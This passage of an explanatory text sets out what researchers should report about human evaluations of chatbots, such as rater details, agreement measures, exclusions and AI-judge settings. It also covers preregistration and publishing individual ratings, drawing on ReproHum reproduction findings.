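| The raters' total number, recruitment, training, language skills, expertise and ties to the team | These show whether the raters could judge the material and how far the result may apply to other people. |
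| The number of scenarios and ratings, the reason for choosing them, and who rated what in which order | These determine the right test and the size of difference the study could detect. |
| The rules for exclusions and the number of raters and ratings removed | Selective exclusions can create a difference between chatbots. |
| Agreement for each dimension, with the name and form of the measure | The same ratings can give very different values, and a good average can hide a dimension on which raters barely agreed. |
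| The difference between chatbots with its confidence interval, the test, and all comparisons made | An average alone doesn't show whether chance could explain the lead. |
| For an AI judge, the exact model, prompt, settings and comparison with people | A change to any of these can change the scores. |
| Pay, warnings and other protection for raters | Readers need to know whether the team treated the raters fairly, and poor conditions can also affect the ratings. |

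Researchers can record many of these details in HEDS, a standard datasheet for human evaluations. Even a completed datasheet can be ambiguous, so Belz and colleagues suggest having an outsider fill it in from the paper to see where that person gets stuck.

Mei and colleagues give an example of how to describe a study, fitting most of the essential details of their own into one paragraph. That paragraph gives 73% agreement on yes-or-no questions, while the methods section of the same paper gives 81%, which shows why readers also need the data.

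### Preregistration and individual ratings

To preregister a study, the team posts a dated plan in a public archive before collecting ratings. For the two-chatbot study, the team might name coherence as the main dimension, fix the number of scenarios and raters, state the exclusion rules and specify a paired t-test. Readers can then check whether the team changed its plan after seeing the results.

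When a team publishes its individual ratings, others can check its work. The file should list every score with codes for the rater, the scenario and the chatbot, and the order in which the rater saw the items. In one study described by Belz and Thomson, two teams recalculated the original scores from the raw answers, and neither matched the published figures or the other team's, which nobody would have noticed without the individual ratings. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, did not have the original individual ratings when they failed to reproduce a study of fluency. Their raters chose "equally good" for 19% to 23% of the pairs, against 33% to 40% in the original, but they could not check whether a few of the original raters had produced most of the ties.

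Of the six kinds of flaw that ReproHum found, a preregistered plan would have discouraged the improvised attention checks and the use of a preferred rater. Publishing individual ratings would have exposed the wrong figures, the wrong number of items, the unequal workloads and the failed shuffling. Neither practice would correct a badly worded question, which is one reason *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (2024) also recommends more piloting and testing, and asks researchers to correct errors they discover after publication.
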